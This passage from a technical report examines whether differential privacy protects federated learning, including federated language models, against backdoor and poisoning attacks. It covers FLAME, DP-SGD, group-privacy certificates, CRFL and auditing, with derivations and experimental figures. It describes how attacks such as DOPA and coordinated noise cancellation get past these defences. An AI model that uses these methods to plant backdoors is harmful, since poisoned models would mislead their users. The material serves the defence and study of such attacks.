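| Clipping alone | 37 / 90 | 26 / unchanged | 60–70 / 20 | 43 / unchanged |
| Clipping and slight noise | 16 / 90 | 14 / – | 55–60 / 17 | 35 / – |
| DP-SGD on every client | 10 / 62 (ε = 3) | 10 / 67 (ε = 2.5) | 43–55 / 15 (ε = 1.7) | 20 / 58 (ε = 1.9) |
| Central | 6 / 78 (ε = 3) | 8 / 78 (ε = 2.8) | 39–50 / 16 (ε = 1.2) | 15 / 55 (ε = 2.2) |

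The paper gives the accuracy of DP-SGD on EMNIST as 62% in some places and 69% in another. Looser privacy guarantees preserved more accuracy but gave less protection against the attack. On EMNIST, DP-SGD with $\varepsilon = 7.5$ left attack success at 47% and accuracy at 82%. On CIFAR-10, the central variant with $\varepsilon = 6$ left attack success at 48% and accuracy at 82%.

Naseri and colleagues concluded that both variants beat clipping alone and clipping with slight noise. For the central variant on EMNIST, however, the noise added almost no protection. Clipping to 3 without noise had already cut the attack's success rate to 7% at about 90% accuracy. Adding noise at the same bound, for $\varepsilon = 3$, cut it only to 6% and lowered accuracy by about 12 points. The run with $\varepsilon = 8$ used a bound of 5 and ended at 38%, against 37% for clipping to 5 alone. The noise did help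 on Reddit and on CIFAR-10, where adding it to clipping at 10 reduced the attack's success rate from 26% to 8%. On Sentiment140, it left a model that was 55% accurate on a task with two possible answers, which is hardly better than chance.

The amount of noise in the central runs is also unclear. On EMNIST the listed settings are $\sigma = 2.5$ and $S = 3$ with 24 clients per round, which would normally put noise of about 0.31 on each coordinate of the average, a hundred times the level in McMahan and colleagues' language model. The pseudocode instead divides by the sampling probability of 0.01, which gives 750, enough to destroy any model. The stated $\varepsilon$ also doesn't apply to this attacker, because the accounting relies on random selection and the attacker took part in all 300 rounds.

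A second series of experiments varied the number of attackers. On EMNIST with 100 clients, all taking part in every round, the central variant with $\varepsilon = 3$ cut the success rate of 10 attackers from 67% to 20% and accuracy from 98% to 82%. DP-SGD cut the success rate of 30 attackers from 97% to 35% and accuracy from about 96% to 70%. These DP-SGD figures, like those in the table, are for attackers who also applied DP-SGD. When only the honest clients applied it, the attack worked better than without differential privacy.

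Li and colleagues tested the DP-SGD variant again in 2026, on the MNIST digits with 30 clients per round. When the attackers followed the protocol and there was no other defence, attack success at $\varepsilon = 5$ was 41% with two malicious clients, 82% with four and 97% with six. With six malicious clients, lowering $\varepsilon$ to 1 reduced attack success only to 77%, while accuracy fell from 89% to 79% and then collapsed at $\varepsilon = 0.5$.

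The result for two malicious clients agrees fairly well with the earlier study, where one attacker in 24 reached 10% at $\varepsilon = 3$ and 47% at $\varepsilon = 7.5$. With more attackers, the two studies' results diverge. Li and colleagues' trigger was an 8-by-8-pixel white square, which is much easier for a model to learn than a single pixel. On Sentiment140 they measured 99% attack success at $\varepsilon = 1$, compared with 20% at $\varepsilon = 1.9$ in the earlier study, but six of their 30 clients were malicious, versus about one in 100 in the earlier study.

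Such differences are common in this field. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built *BackFed*, a benchmark for backdoor attacks and defences, and found that studies differ in the number of attackers, how often they take part and how data vary between honest clients. They also found errors in published code, and fixing one in a well-known attack made the attack much less effective. The older figures suggest that the noise can help when few clients are malicious, but they are poor estimates of how much it helps.

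### FLAME and the search for the smallest sufficient noise

Noise that is strong enough to remove a backdoor by itself tends to ruin the model. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, try to lower the amount needed by removing the most harmful updates first. The server carries out three steps in each round:

1. It compares the angles between the clients' models and keeps the largest dense group, which must contain more than half of the clients.
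2. It sets the clipping bound $S_t$ to the median length of all updates, including the rejected ones, and clips the remaining updates to it.
3. It averages them and adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\lambda S_t$ to each parameter, where $\lambda = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}$.

The argument for adding noise is based on the definition of differential privacy. If one dataset is clean and another contains the backdoor, a small $\varepsilon$ means that training produces nearly the same models from both, so the backdoor has no effect. The accompanying proof that filtering and clipping reduce the required noise covers only linear models.

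The values of $\varepsilon$ are too large for the inequality to rule anything out. Nguyen and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.001$ for images and word prediction, which gives $\varepsilon$ of 3,705 and 4,191, and $\lambda = 0.01$ for detecting attacks on home devices, which gives 395. Even the smallest of these lets the probability of an outcome grow by a factor of $e^{395}$, a number with 172 digits, when no probability can exceed 1. FLAME's noise is a small multiple of the median update length, and experiments are needed to show that the multiple is large enough.

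In one such experiment, on network traffic from home devices, 40 of 100 clients were malicious. Without filtering or clipping, the attack's success rate was still 100% with noise of 0.01 per parameter. Noise of 0.10 stopped the attack but reduced accuracy to 54.2%. After filtering and clipping, noise of 0.01 was enough to stop it, and accuracy stayed at 100%. The experiment included no run without noise, so it does not show whether the 0.01 was needed. In another test, attackers varied how much of their data they poisoned so that their models blended in with honest ones. With filtering alone, the attack's success rate was 100%. Adding clipping and noise reduced it to 0%, but the test did not separate their effects.

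Nguyen and colleagues also compared FLAME with plain clipping and noise, against attackers who train their models to resemble honest ones and then scale them up. On CIFAR-10, plain clipping and noise stopped the backdoor, but accuracy dropped to 78.9%, compared with 92.2% for an unattacked model. On the home-device data, 14.8% of attacks still succeeded and accuracy fell from 100% to 82.3%. FLAME stopped the attack on both, with accuracy at most 0.3 points below the unattacked model. It did less well against the rare-input backdoors of Wang and colleagues. It cut attack success from 42.8% to 4.0%, but accuracy fell from 84.3% to 79.3%.

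Some reports of attacks that defeat FLAME should be read with care. Jing Xu and colleagues reported that their attack on graph neural networks got past FLAME, but according to Nguyen and colleagues, Xu's team had implemented only FLAME's filter, and later corrected the statement.

In *DOPA*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested a newer attack in which the attacker controls one client, selected about five times in a 50-round window. Before poisoning its data, the client trains several copies of the shared model with different data and learning rates to imitate the variety among honest clients. It then searches for a trigger pattern that fools all the copies. Across 12 defences, including FLAME with $\lambda = 0.001$ and clipping with slight noise, the attack succeeded 70–100% of the time in most scenarios. Clipping and noise limit how far the attacker can move the model, but a trigger fitted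 to the model needs only a small move because the model already tends to misclassify inputs that contain it.

In Li and colleagues' experiments, the honest clients ran DP-SGD before FLAME processed their updates. With $\varepsilon = 5$ and six malicious clients out of 30, attackers who followed the protocol succeeded against FLAME 69% of the time, while attackers who coordinated their noise so that it cancelled in the sum succeeded 99.99% of the time.

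### Slight noise and calibrated noise

An operator can choose the noise level by testing or by privacy accounting. Slight noise is an amount that blunts the attacks in a test without hurting accuracy much, as in Sun and colleagues' run with a clipping bound of 5. Calibrated noise is the amount that the accounting requires for a stated $\varepsilon$.

When the noise is slight, the push-to-noise ratio is very large. FLAME's noise for images and word prediction is equivalent to a noise multiplier of $\sigma = 0.001 \times 100 = 0.1$ on the sum of 100 updates. One malicious client present for 100 rounds then has a ratio of 100, so the noise cannot hide its steady push. Where such weak noise lowers attack success, it probably disrupts backdoors that the model has learned only weakly, and it may have little effect if the attacker trains a sturdier backdoor.

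Naseri and colleagues also tested how well each kind of differential privacy protects participants' data. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-100 with four participants. One participant tried to tell whether a given picture was in the others' training data, a task where random guessing is right 50% of the time.

| Defence | Accuracy of the classifier | Attacker's accuracy, observing only | Attacker's accuracy, interfering with training |
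|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| Clipping and slight noise | 76% | 70% | 71% |
| Central, ε = 5.8 | 69% | 58% | 52% |
| DP-SGD on every client, ε = 8.6 | 68% | 52% | 55% |

Slight noise lowered accuracy by six points and gave almost no privacy. Calibrated noise lowered accuracy by 13 or 14 points and left the attacker doing little better than random guessing.

The accuracy lost to calibrated noise depends heavily on the number of clients. McMahan and colleagues averaged over 5,000 users per round and lost only about a tenth of a percentage point. In small federations, or when each client has to add enough noise to protect itself alone, the noise can make large models impractical to train. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026), a study of federated training of language models, had each client clip its update to length 5 and add its own noise. Training stayed stable only up to a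 noise multiplier of 0.0001, and even that clearly reduced the model's usefulness. The study describes this noise as light and not a practical privacy defence. By the rule for a single release, a client that wants $\varepsilon$ of about 1 at $\delta = 10^{-5}$ needs a multiplier of 4.8 for one round, which is 48,000 times as large.

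## How does a privacy guarantee become a proof against poisoning?

The privacy inequality holds for any data that a client might contribute, including data that an attacker chose to do harm. A backdoored model is one possible outcome of training, so a single malicious client can raise its probability to at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times what it would be without that client, plus $\delta$. Researchers use this limit to derive certificates, which are proofs that fewer than a stated number of malicious clients cannot change a prediction, whatever they send.

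*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) made the argument for models trained on one central dataset. Xie and colleagues extended it to federated learning and added a certificate for single predictions.

### From one malicious client to several

The definition of differential privacy concerns a change in one client's data, but an attacker may control several clients. Group privacy extends the guarantee to them. Let $D$ be the clients' honest data and $D'$ the data after an attacker has taken over $k$ clients. Going from $D$ to $D'$ takes $k$ steps of one client each. Each step multiplies the probability by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ and adds at most $\delta$, and later steps also multiply the $\delta$ that earlier steps added. The result is

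$$\Pr[M(D)\in E] \le e^{k\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in E] + \delta_k, \qquad \delta_k = \frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\,\delta$$

where the fraction is the sum $1 + e^{\varepsilon} + \dots + e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}$. The inequality also holds with $D$ and $D'$ swapped.

With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and five malicious clients, the factor is $e^{2.5} \approx 12$, so a 1% chance of a backdoored model can rise to about 12%. With ten malicious clients the factor is about 148, which puts the upper bound above 100%, so the inequality no longer limits the chance of a backdoor.

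### Certified prediction

A classifier gives each class $c$ a confidence $f_c$ between 0 and 1. Training is random, so the confidence for a given input varies from run to run. Let $F_c(D)$ be its average over all possible training runs on the data $D$. Xie and colleagues define the prediction as the class with the highest average. Call that class $A$ and the runner-up $B$.

To apply group privacy to an average, they write it as an integral of probabilities:

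$$F_c(D) = \int_0^1 \Pr[f_c > a]\,da$$

For each threshold $a$, the models with $f_c > a$ form a set $E$, and group privacy bounds its probability. Integrating over $a$ gives the same bound for the averages:

$$F_c(D) \le e^{k\varepsilon}F_c(D') + \delta_k \qquad\text{and}\qquad F_c(D') \le e^{k\varepsilon}F_c(D) + \delta_k$$

The first inequality prevents $k$ malicious clients from pushing $A$'s average confidence below $(F_A - \delta_k)/e^{k\varepsilon}$. The second prevents them from raising $B$'s above $e^{k\varepsilon}F_B + \delta_k$. Every other class starts at or below $B$, so the same ceiling applies to it. Class $A$ therefore stays on top if

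$$F_A > e^{2k\varepsilon}F_B + (1 + e^{k\varepsilon})\,\delta_k$$

Solving for $k$ shows that the prediction holds for every $k$ below

$$K = \frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\ln\frac{F_A(e^{\varepsilon}-1)+\delta}{F_B(e^{\varepsilon}-1)+\delta}$$

Suppose $F_A = 0.9$, $F_B = 0.05$ and $\delta$ is small enough to ignore. The logarithm is then $\ln 18 \approx 2.9$, so at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, $K \approx 2.9$ and the prediction is certified against two malicious clients. Two clients can push $A$'s average no lower than 0.33 and $B$'s no higher than 0.14, so the prediction stays $A$. With three, the limits are 0.20 and 0.22, so the proof no longer rules out a changed prediction, although an attack that reaches those limits may not exist.

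At $\varepsilon = 3$, $K$ is 0.48, so the formula doesn't cover even one malicious client. McMahan and colleagues' language model has a guarantee of $\varepsilon \approx 4.6$, and covering one client at that level would require $A$'s confidence to be about 10,000 times $B$'s.

The term $\delta$ matters most when the model is very confident. With $F_A = 1$ and $F_B = 0$, $K$ would be infinite if $\delta$ were zero. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, $K$ is 11 for $\delta = 10^{-5}$ and 5.4 for $\delta = 0.0029$, the value Xie and colleagues use for 200 clients.

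### Why a smaller ε can certify fewer clients

Lowering $\varepsilon$ raises $K$ for fixed confidences, but it also requires more noise, which changes the confidences. The confidences below are invented to show this effect for a ten-class classifier.

| ε | Average confidence in A | Average confidence in B | K | Malicious clients covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.58 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 1.57 | 1 |
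| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 2.89 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 2.29 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 1.12 | 1 |

As $\varepsilon$ falls, $K$ grows only while the logarithm of the confidence ratio falls more slowly than $\varepsilon$. Once noise has lowered the model's confidence enough, cutting $\varepsilon$ further reduces $K$. Accuracy can also drop quickly at this point. A model that Xie and colleagues trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones was 97% accurate at $\varepsilon \approx 0.63$ and 73% accurate at $\varepsilon \approx 0.28$.

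The formula depends on $\varepsilon$ and the confidences, not on how training reached that $\varepsilon$. An operator choosing between two private training methods with the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ can therefore pick the one that produces more confident correct predictions.

### A limit on how well the attacker can do

Certified prediction concerns one input at a time, whereas Ma and colleagues bound the attacker's overall success. They give each trained model $\theta$ a cost $C(\theta)$ that the attacker wants to make small, for example the model's loss on backdoored inputs, measured against the attacker's chosen label. $J(D)$ is the average cost over training runs on dataset $D$. Xie and colleagues call this quantity attack inefficacy, because a high value means a failed attack.

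If the cost is always between 0 and $\bar C$, the same integral argument gives

$$J(D') \ge e^{-k\varepsilon}J(D) - \frac{1-e^{-k\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\,\delta\,\bar C$$

With $\delta = 0$, the attacker can never reduce its cost to zero, and reducing it by a factor of $\tau$ takes at least $\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\tau$ poisoned clients. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, a tenfold reduction takes at least five. With a positive $\delta$, the proof no longer rules out a cost of zero once the number of poisoned clients $k$ is large enough. At the same $\varepsilon$, if $\delta = 10^{-5}$ and the clean cost equals its maximum $\bar C$, this happens at 23 clients.

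The tightness of the bound depends on how the attacker's cost is defined. Suppose a backdoor fails on 98% of triggered inputs when all clients are honest, and the cost is the failure rate. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and two malicious clients, the cost can't fall below 36%, so the attack could succeed up to 64% of the time. Ma and colleagues also prove a bound for costs that are never positive, which an attack can multiply by at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$. If the cost is minus the attack success rate, it starts at −2% and can fall only to −5.4%. Both bounds apply to the same attack, so its average success rate is at most 5.4%.

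In Xie and colleagues' tests, a smaller $\varepsilon$ always strengthened the bound on attack cost, but it helped certified prediction only up to a point. However, a high attack cost doesn't mean the model is useful, because a model that guesses at random can also frustrate the attacker.

Ma and colleagues designed attacks on two private training methods for simple regression models. The attacks worked once the attacker could alter enough records, but they did less damage than the theorem permits. Either better attacks exist or the bound is too pessimistic, and *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice? (2023)* describes the bound as loose.

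### Where the proofs give away too much

The trick of rewriting the cost also improves certified prediction. This calculation is not in Xie and colleagues' paper, but it follows from the same inequality. The confidence that the model withholds from $A$, $1 - f_A$, is also between 0 and 1, so malicious clients can multiply its average by at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$, apart from the $\delta$ term. In the example with $F_A = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, three clients can raise it from 0.1 to 0.45, which leaves $A$ with at least 0.55. The ceiling for $B$ is 0.22, so the prediction is safe against three clients instead of two. Ignoring $\delta$, it holds as long as

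$$k < \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{1}{1 - F_A + F_B}$$

Group privacy also makes the bound looser, because it holds for every private procedure and so doesn't depend on the particular shape of Gaussian noise. *Auditing Private Prediction* (2024) notes that specific mechanisms such as the Gaussian allow more exact bounds.

With Gaussian noise, $k$ clients that act together are like one client with a clipping bound of $kS$. If every client takes part in all $T$ rounds, an observer who wants to know whether the $k$ clients took part faces a task no easier than telling apart two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means $r = k\sqrt{T}/\sigma$ apart. This $r$ is the push-to-noise ratio from the previous section. With $\Phi$ as the standard normal distribution function, the limits on the confidences become

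$$F_A(D') \ge \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(F_A) - r\right), \qquad F_B(D') \le \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(F_B) + r\right)$$

For $F_A = 0.9$ and $F_B = 0.05$, the prediction is safe while $r$ is below 1.46. Noise that gives exactly $\varepsilon = 0.5$ at $\delta = 10^{-5}$ limits one client's ratio to about 0.14, so the certificate covers ten clients, while the general formula covers two. At $\varepsilon = 3$, the ratio per client is about 0.72, so the certificate covers two clients, while the general formula covers none.

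The mathematics is harder when the server samples clients. *Unified Mechanism-Specific Amplification by Subsampling and Group Privacy Amplification* (2024) derives tight group guarantees for sampled training by finding the worst case over every mix of added and removed group members. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) applies such accounting to poisoning certificates for centrally trained image classifiers. It uses the privacy profile, the curve of all $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ pairs that a training method satisfies, whereas the formula for $K$ uses only one pair. It finds that when the noise is large relative to the sampling rate, sampled training behaves much like unsampled training with the noise divided by that rate. This agrees with the ratio $kq\sqrt{T}/\sigma$ for clients that take part in a fraction $q$ of rounds.

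Sharper accounting can only improve the certificates so far, because attacks also put a floor under $\varepsilon$. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, read the theorem backwards. They trained many models on clean data and many on data with $k$ poisoned records, and counted how often each group passed a test for the poison. If the two rates are $p_0$ and $p_1$ and $\delta$ is zero, group privacy requires

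$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{p_0}{p_1}$$

A poisoning attack that succeeds more often than a claimed $\varepsilon$ allows disproves that claim. Ordinary backdoors gave weak evidence because clipping reduced their effect. Jagielski and colleagues designed a backdoor that pushes the model in the direction in which the training data vary least, where even a small push stands out. For DP-SGD with common settings, the attack's success rate gave a lower bound on $\varepsilon$ within about a factor of ten of the proven value. Better analysis could therefore lower the proven $\varepsilon$ in those settings by at most about a factor of ten. A tenfold reduction would let the general formula certify roughly ten times as many poisoned records.

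### What the certificates assume

Xie and colleagues let the attacker control its clients completely, including their data, their training and the updates they send. They assume a trustworthy server that does the clipping and adds the noise. If clients do either step instead, malicious ones can break this assumption, as a later section discusses. Malicious clients may study each round's model before choosing their next update, because privacy accounting allows each round to depend on earlier ones, but they must not know the noise in advance.

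The certificate also inherits the assumptions behind $\varepsilon$, such as the random selection of clients.

**An average over many models.** The certified prediction comes from the average confidence over all possible training runs, and a single released model can disagree with it. Nobody can compute this average exactly for a neural network, so Xie and colleagues trained 1,000 models to estimate it for certified prediction and 100 for attack cost. To allow for chance, they also computed certificates with the estimate for $A$ lowered and the estimate for $B$ raised by

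$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\psi)}{2O}}$$

where $O$ is the number of models and $\psi$ is the accepted risk of error in each estimate. With 1,000 models and $\psi = 0.01$, the margin is 0.048. In the example, 0.9 and 0.05 become 0.852 and 0.098, and $K$ at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ falls from 2.9 to 2.2. With 100 models the margin is 0.15 and $K$ is 1.3, which covers only one client.

Simulations can run such repeated training in parallel, but a federation of phones would have to go through its whole training 1,000 times. Each run also uses the clients' data again, so by simple addition, 1,000 runs at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ have a total $\varepsilon$ of 500, which is too large to protect anyone. The robustness proof still holds because it depends only on the $\varepsilon$ of one run.

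Group privacy still gives a weaker guarantee to an operator who releases one model. If 99% of honest runs would label an input correctly, two malicious clients at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ can raise the chance of a wrong label from 1% to at most about 2.7%, plus the small $\delta$ term. This bounds the risk before training starts, but it can't show that the resulting model is sound.

The theorem uses the confidences under honest training, which an operator can't observe if some clients may already be malicious. Group privacy holds in both directions, so the operator can use the observed confidences in the formula instead. If they give $K = 2.9$ and at most two clients are malicious, honest training would have led to the same prediction. To protect against a backdoor, the operator has to do this calculation on the input with the trigger.

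Many privacy analyses compute $\varepsilon$ for adding or removing a client, which changes the sum of clipped updates by at most $S$. An attacker who takes over an existing client replaces its honest update with a malicious one, which can change the sum by up to $2S$ if the two updates point in opposite directions. Xie and colleagues scale their noise to $S$, although their poisoned dataset $D'$ replaces clients' data.

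Replacing a client means removing one and adding another, so it counts as two steps in group privacy. If $\varepsilon$ is defined for adding or removing one client, $k$ must therefore stay below $K/2$. In the example at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the limit falls from 2.9 to 1.4, and the certificate covers one hijacked client instead of two. An operator can avoid the halving by certifying instead that the prediction is the same as if the malicious clients had never joined.

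**Sample-level privacy.** Xie and colleagues prove that the same formulas hold when $\varepsilon$ applies to single records, with $k$ now counting poisoned records. A $K$ of 2.9 then covers two records, while one malicious client may hold hundreds. This version also assumes that malicious clients may tamper with their data but still run DP-SGD as prescribed. Xie and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that devices in federated learning often run a fixed program that the operator supplies.

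The proof has to assume that an attacker adds the required noise to its own update. When clients take several local steps, the proof's limit on a poisoned record's influence depends only on the noise added by the client holding that record, which is the attacker.

### Compared with what?

The certificates compare two privately trained models, one with malicious clients and one without. They don't show that private training makes a model safer than ordinary training would. *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?* (Oprea and Jagielski, 2021) compared private with ordinary training on a small central dataset. The task was to tell handwritten threes from fives with logistic regression, and the private method added random noise to the training objective. The attacker replaced five training images with mislabelled copies of one test image to make the model misclassify that image.

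The vulnerability score is based on the loss on the targeted image. It is 0 if the private model, trained on poisoned data, does as well as an ordinary model trained on clean data, and 1 if it does as badly as an ordinary model trained on poisoned data. The median score was 9 at $\varepsilon = 2$ and 27 at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, so the private models had much higher loss on the targets than poisoned models with no defence. Much of this damage probably comes from the noise, which lowered accuracy from 100% to 91% at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ even without an attack. The images that the noise most often caused the model to misclassify were also easy to poison.

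Clipping gradients to 0.2 without adding noise did better. The median score was 0.24, and the model was more robust than an ordinary one in 60% of cases. Oprea and Jagielski concluded that much of the robustness others had credited to differential privacy may come from clipping.

These results don't contradict the theorems, because a private model can be barely affected by five poisoned records and still be wrong about the targeted image. Xie and colleagues allow for this by reporting certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model labels correctly and whose certificate covers $k$ malicious clients. Wrong predictions don't count towards it, even if they are certified.

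### A certificate without differential privacy

*CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) obtains a certificate differently, with less noise and a single training run. After averaging the updates, the server clips the whole model to a maximum length $\rho$ and adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $s_0$ to each parameter. In the last round it only clips. To classify an input, CRFL makes 1,000 noisy copies of the final model and takes a majority vote.

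CRFL certifies predictions against backdoors whose trigger is small enough, where the size is the Euclidean length of the change that the attacker makes to each poisoned record. A small trigger changes the gradients only slightly, so the malicious updates shift the average by a limited distance in the round of the attack. The server's noise then makes the models with and without the attack hard to tell apart. In each later round, honest training, clipping and fresh noise shrink the remaining difference, which the proof measures as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, by a factor of at least

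$$2\,\Phi\left(\frac{\rho}{s_0}\right) - 1$$

If the top class gets a share $p_A$ of the votes and the runner-up gets $p_B$, the prediction is safe as long as the remaining difference is at most $-\ln\left(1 - (\sqrt{p_A} - \sqrt{p_B})^2\right)$. With shares of 0.7 and 0.1, this limit is 0.32.

In theory, enough honest rounds after the attack would remove the effect of a trigger of any size. In practice each round does very little, because $\rho$ limits the length of the whole model while $s_0$ is the noise on one parameter. When $\rho = 2s_0$, the difference shrinks by about 5% a round, but in a model with 10,000 parameters the noise would be about 50 times as long as the model. At $\rho = 6s_0$, the difference shrinks by only about two parts in a billion a round. In the CRFL experiments, longer training raised certified accuracy but did not increase the size of the largest trigger that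 the method could certify.

CRFL also assumes much more about the attack than a certificate from differential privacy does, and its proof requires a convex loss, which rules out ordinary neural networks. The experiments use logistic regression. All malicious clients must attack together in one round and behave honestly afterwards. The certified size depends on how many clients attack, how much of their data they poison and how much they scale up their updates, none of which the server normally knows. Doubling the scaling factor halves the certified size. The experiments use a constant that holds for two records with the same label, so their certificates cover the trigger pattern but not the attacker's change to the label. The CRFL certificate doesn't apply to an attacker who writes its update directly, because that attacker needs no trigger in its training data.

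## How many malicious clients do these proofs cover in practice?

When Xie and colleagues tested their theorems on federations of 200 clients, the proofs covered about four malicious clients at best. The privacy levels that Google publishes for its phone keyboard are too weak for the general formula to cover even one. Tighter analysis improves both results, but on phones the proofs still cover far fewer malicious clients than an attacker could afford to control.

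### Four clients out of 200

Xie and colleagues trained models to tell handwritten zeros from ones (MNIST), airplanes from birds (CIFAR), and positive tweets from negative ones (Sentiment140, where each client is one Twitter account). For each privacy level, they computed $K$ from the average confidences of 1,000 models. The table shows the privacy level at which the proof covered the most malicious clients.

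| | MNIST | CIFAR | Sentiment140 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients in all | 200 | 200 | 805 |
| Clients per round | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| Rounds of training | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Noise multiplier σ | 1.8 | 6 | 4 |
| Best ε | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Accuracy at that ε | 97.4% | 64.4% | about 55% |
| Accuracy without differential privacy | 99.7% | 81.9% | 64.3% |

Guessing would be right about half the time on these tasks, so the model trained on tweets at the best $\varepsilon$ is of little use. On CIFAR, the best $\varepsilon$ lowers accuracy by more than 17 points, even though those models started from one that Xie and colleagues had trained without privacy on a similar set of pictures. MNIST is the only dataset where the best $\varepsilon$ gives a useful model, and the largest certified number of malicious clients there was about four.

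The model labels 97% of test images correctly when no client is malicious, but no test image is covered against more than four malicious clients. With $\varepsilon = 0.63$ and $\delta = 0.0029$, the condition from the previous section requires an average confidence in the top class of 78% to cover one malicious client, 93% for two, 98.1% for three and 99.7% for four. Even a model that is always completely sure doesn't meet the condition for five. Each extra client multiplies the required ratio between the two confidences by $e^{2\varepsilon}$, here about 3.5. If $\varepsilon$ covers adding or removing a client and the attacker takes over existing ones, the limit drops from four to two.

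Four malicious clients out of 200 is 2%, far more than the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider practical on phones. But training lasted only three rounds, and each client had a 10% chance of selection in each round, so the four malicious clients would send 1.2 updates in total on average. Keyboard models train for thousands of rounds, and each round in which a malicious client takes part gives it another chance to influence the model.

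The same $\varepsilon$ protects against many more poisoned records when it applies to whole clients. At $\varepsilon \approx 0.4$ on MNIST, Xie and colleagues certified about five malicious clients with user-level privacy and about 12 poisoned images with sample-level privacy. They estimated that the five clients held roughly 1,250 images. That looks too high, because MNIST has only about 12,700 training images of zeros and ones, or about 63 for each of 200 clients. Five clients would then hold about 300 images, which is still 25 times as many as 12.

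### What changes the number

Because the theorem uses only $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ and the confidences, Xie and colleagues could compare clipping rules at equal privacy. They clipped either the whole update or each layer separately, and set the bound either in advance or at the median length of the clients' updates. Clipping the whole update to a fixed bound certified robustness against the most malicious clients on MNIST, while median clipping did best on CIFAR and Sentiment140, probably because update lengths differ a lot between datasets and a fixed bound suits some better than others. The median results are slightly too good because the server computed the median without noise, which leaks a little information that $\varepsilon$ doesn't include. Xie and colleagues acknowledge this leak and consider it small.

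When Xie and colleagues made the data uneven by giving clients different mixtures of labels and different amounts of data, the shared model became less accurate and less confident, and the certificates covered fewer malicious clients. The best $\varepsilon$ also changed without a clear pattern. On MNIST it was 0.62 with even data, 0.28 with moderately uneven data and 0.41 with the most uneven data. An operator therefore can't assume that the best $\varepsilon$ from someone else's experiment will be the best for their own data.

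Harder tasks also lower the number of malicious clients covered. Xie and colleagues repeated the MNIST and CIFAR experiments with all ten classes, using values of $\varepsilon$ up to about 15 to keep reasonable accuracy, and they describe the resulting $K$ as relatively small. At $\varepsilon = 1.82$, one of the values they used, a prediction with 90% average confidence in the top class and 3% in the runner-up has $K = 0.93$ if $\delta$ is still 0.0029, which covers no malicious clients. Since most real models have many more than two possible outputs, the ten-class results are a better guide to practice than the headline figure of four.

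### The cost of training 1,000 models

In a simulation, these proofs require modest computing time. A round of training on Sentiment140 took 6.11 seconds with differential privacy and 6.06 without, so training 1,000 models for three rounds each takes about five hours on one machine. Computing the certificates from the finished models took 0.04 seconds.

Xu and colleagues discuss runs of 3,000 rounds with 6,500 phones in each round, and they estimate that about 4.2 million phones were available to train the model for Spanish in Spain. To train 1,000 such models, each phone would have to take part about 4,600 times. A timer in that project limited each phone to taking part once every 24 hours, so the training would take more than 12 years.

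Xie and colleagues add up the privacy loss across all the models they train. In one example they train only 70 CIFAR models at $\varepsilon = 0.1451$ each, for a total of 10.15, and still certify robustness against about four malicious clients. Using so few models weakens the guarantee, which holds with 80% confidence, and the margin for chance lowers the average confidence in the top class by 0.11.

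Adding up the privacy loss this way greatly overstates the total. For privacy accounting, 70 models that train for one round each are equivalent to a single run of 70 rounds. The approximation for sampled clients from earlier in this report, $q\sqrt{T(e^{1/\sigma^2}-1)}$, gives 0.28 for such a run, which corresponds to an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.6 at the same $\delta$. For the 1,000 MNIST models, the total $\varepsilon$ is roughly 14 instead of 630. That is still too large to give clients real protection, but the total for 70 models is acceptable.

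An operator who can't train many models also loses accuracy. On CIFAR at $\varepsilon = 0.53$, Xie and colleagues report that single models average 78.6% accuracy, while averaging the confidences of 100 models gives 86.5%.

### Sharper accounting from 2026

Two papers from 2026 tighten certificates for models trained on one central dataset. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, from May, covers an attacker who adds or removes up to $R$ training records before DP-SGD training. It computes a separate bound for each split of $R$ into additions and removals and takes the weakest, which is tighter than using one bound for all splits. The certificate is the best possible using only the vote shares and the noise and sampling settings, so proving more would require looking at the data or the network itself.

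The paper shows its gains only in plots, but its settings allow a rough calculation. The CIFAR-10 models were trained for 8 passes over 50,000 images in batches of 128, with a noise multiplier of 3. The previous section's approximation divides the noise multiplier by the sampling rate, which gives $3 \times 50{,}000/128 \approx 1{,}170$, so over 3,125 steps one record has a push-to-noise ratio of about 0.048. For average confidences of 0.9 and 0.05, the Gaussian limits then cover 30 poisoned records, while the general formula at $\delta = 10^{-5}$ covers nine.

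The paper also corrects an error in an earlier proof meant to improve on group privacy. The error was to assume that a group of $r$ records can shift the sum of gradients no further than one record can, when the group can shift it up to $r$ times as far. Certificates that rely on the earlier bound therefore overstate robustness.

A proof that covers 30 records does not protect against a malicious client that holds 250. To cover whole clients, each client has to be treated as one record in the analysis. This works if the server clips each client's finished update to $S$, as DP-SGD clips each record's gradient, and picks clients at random, as DP-SGD picks records for a batch.

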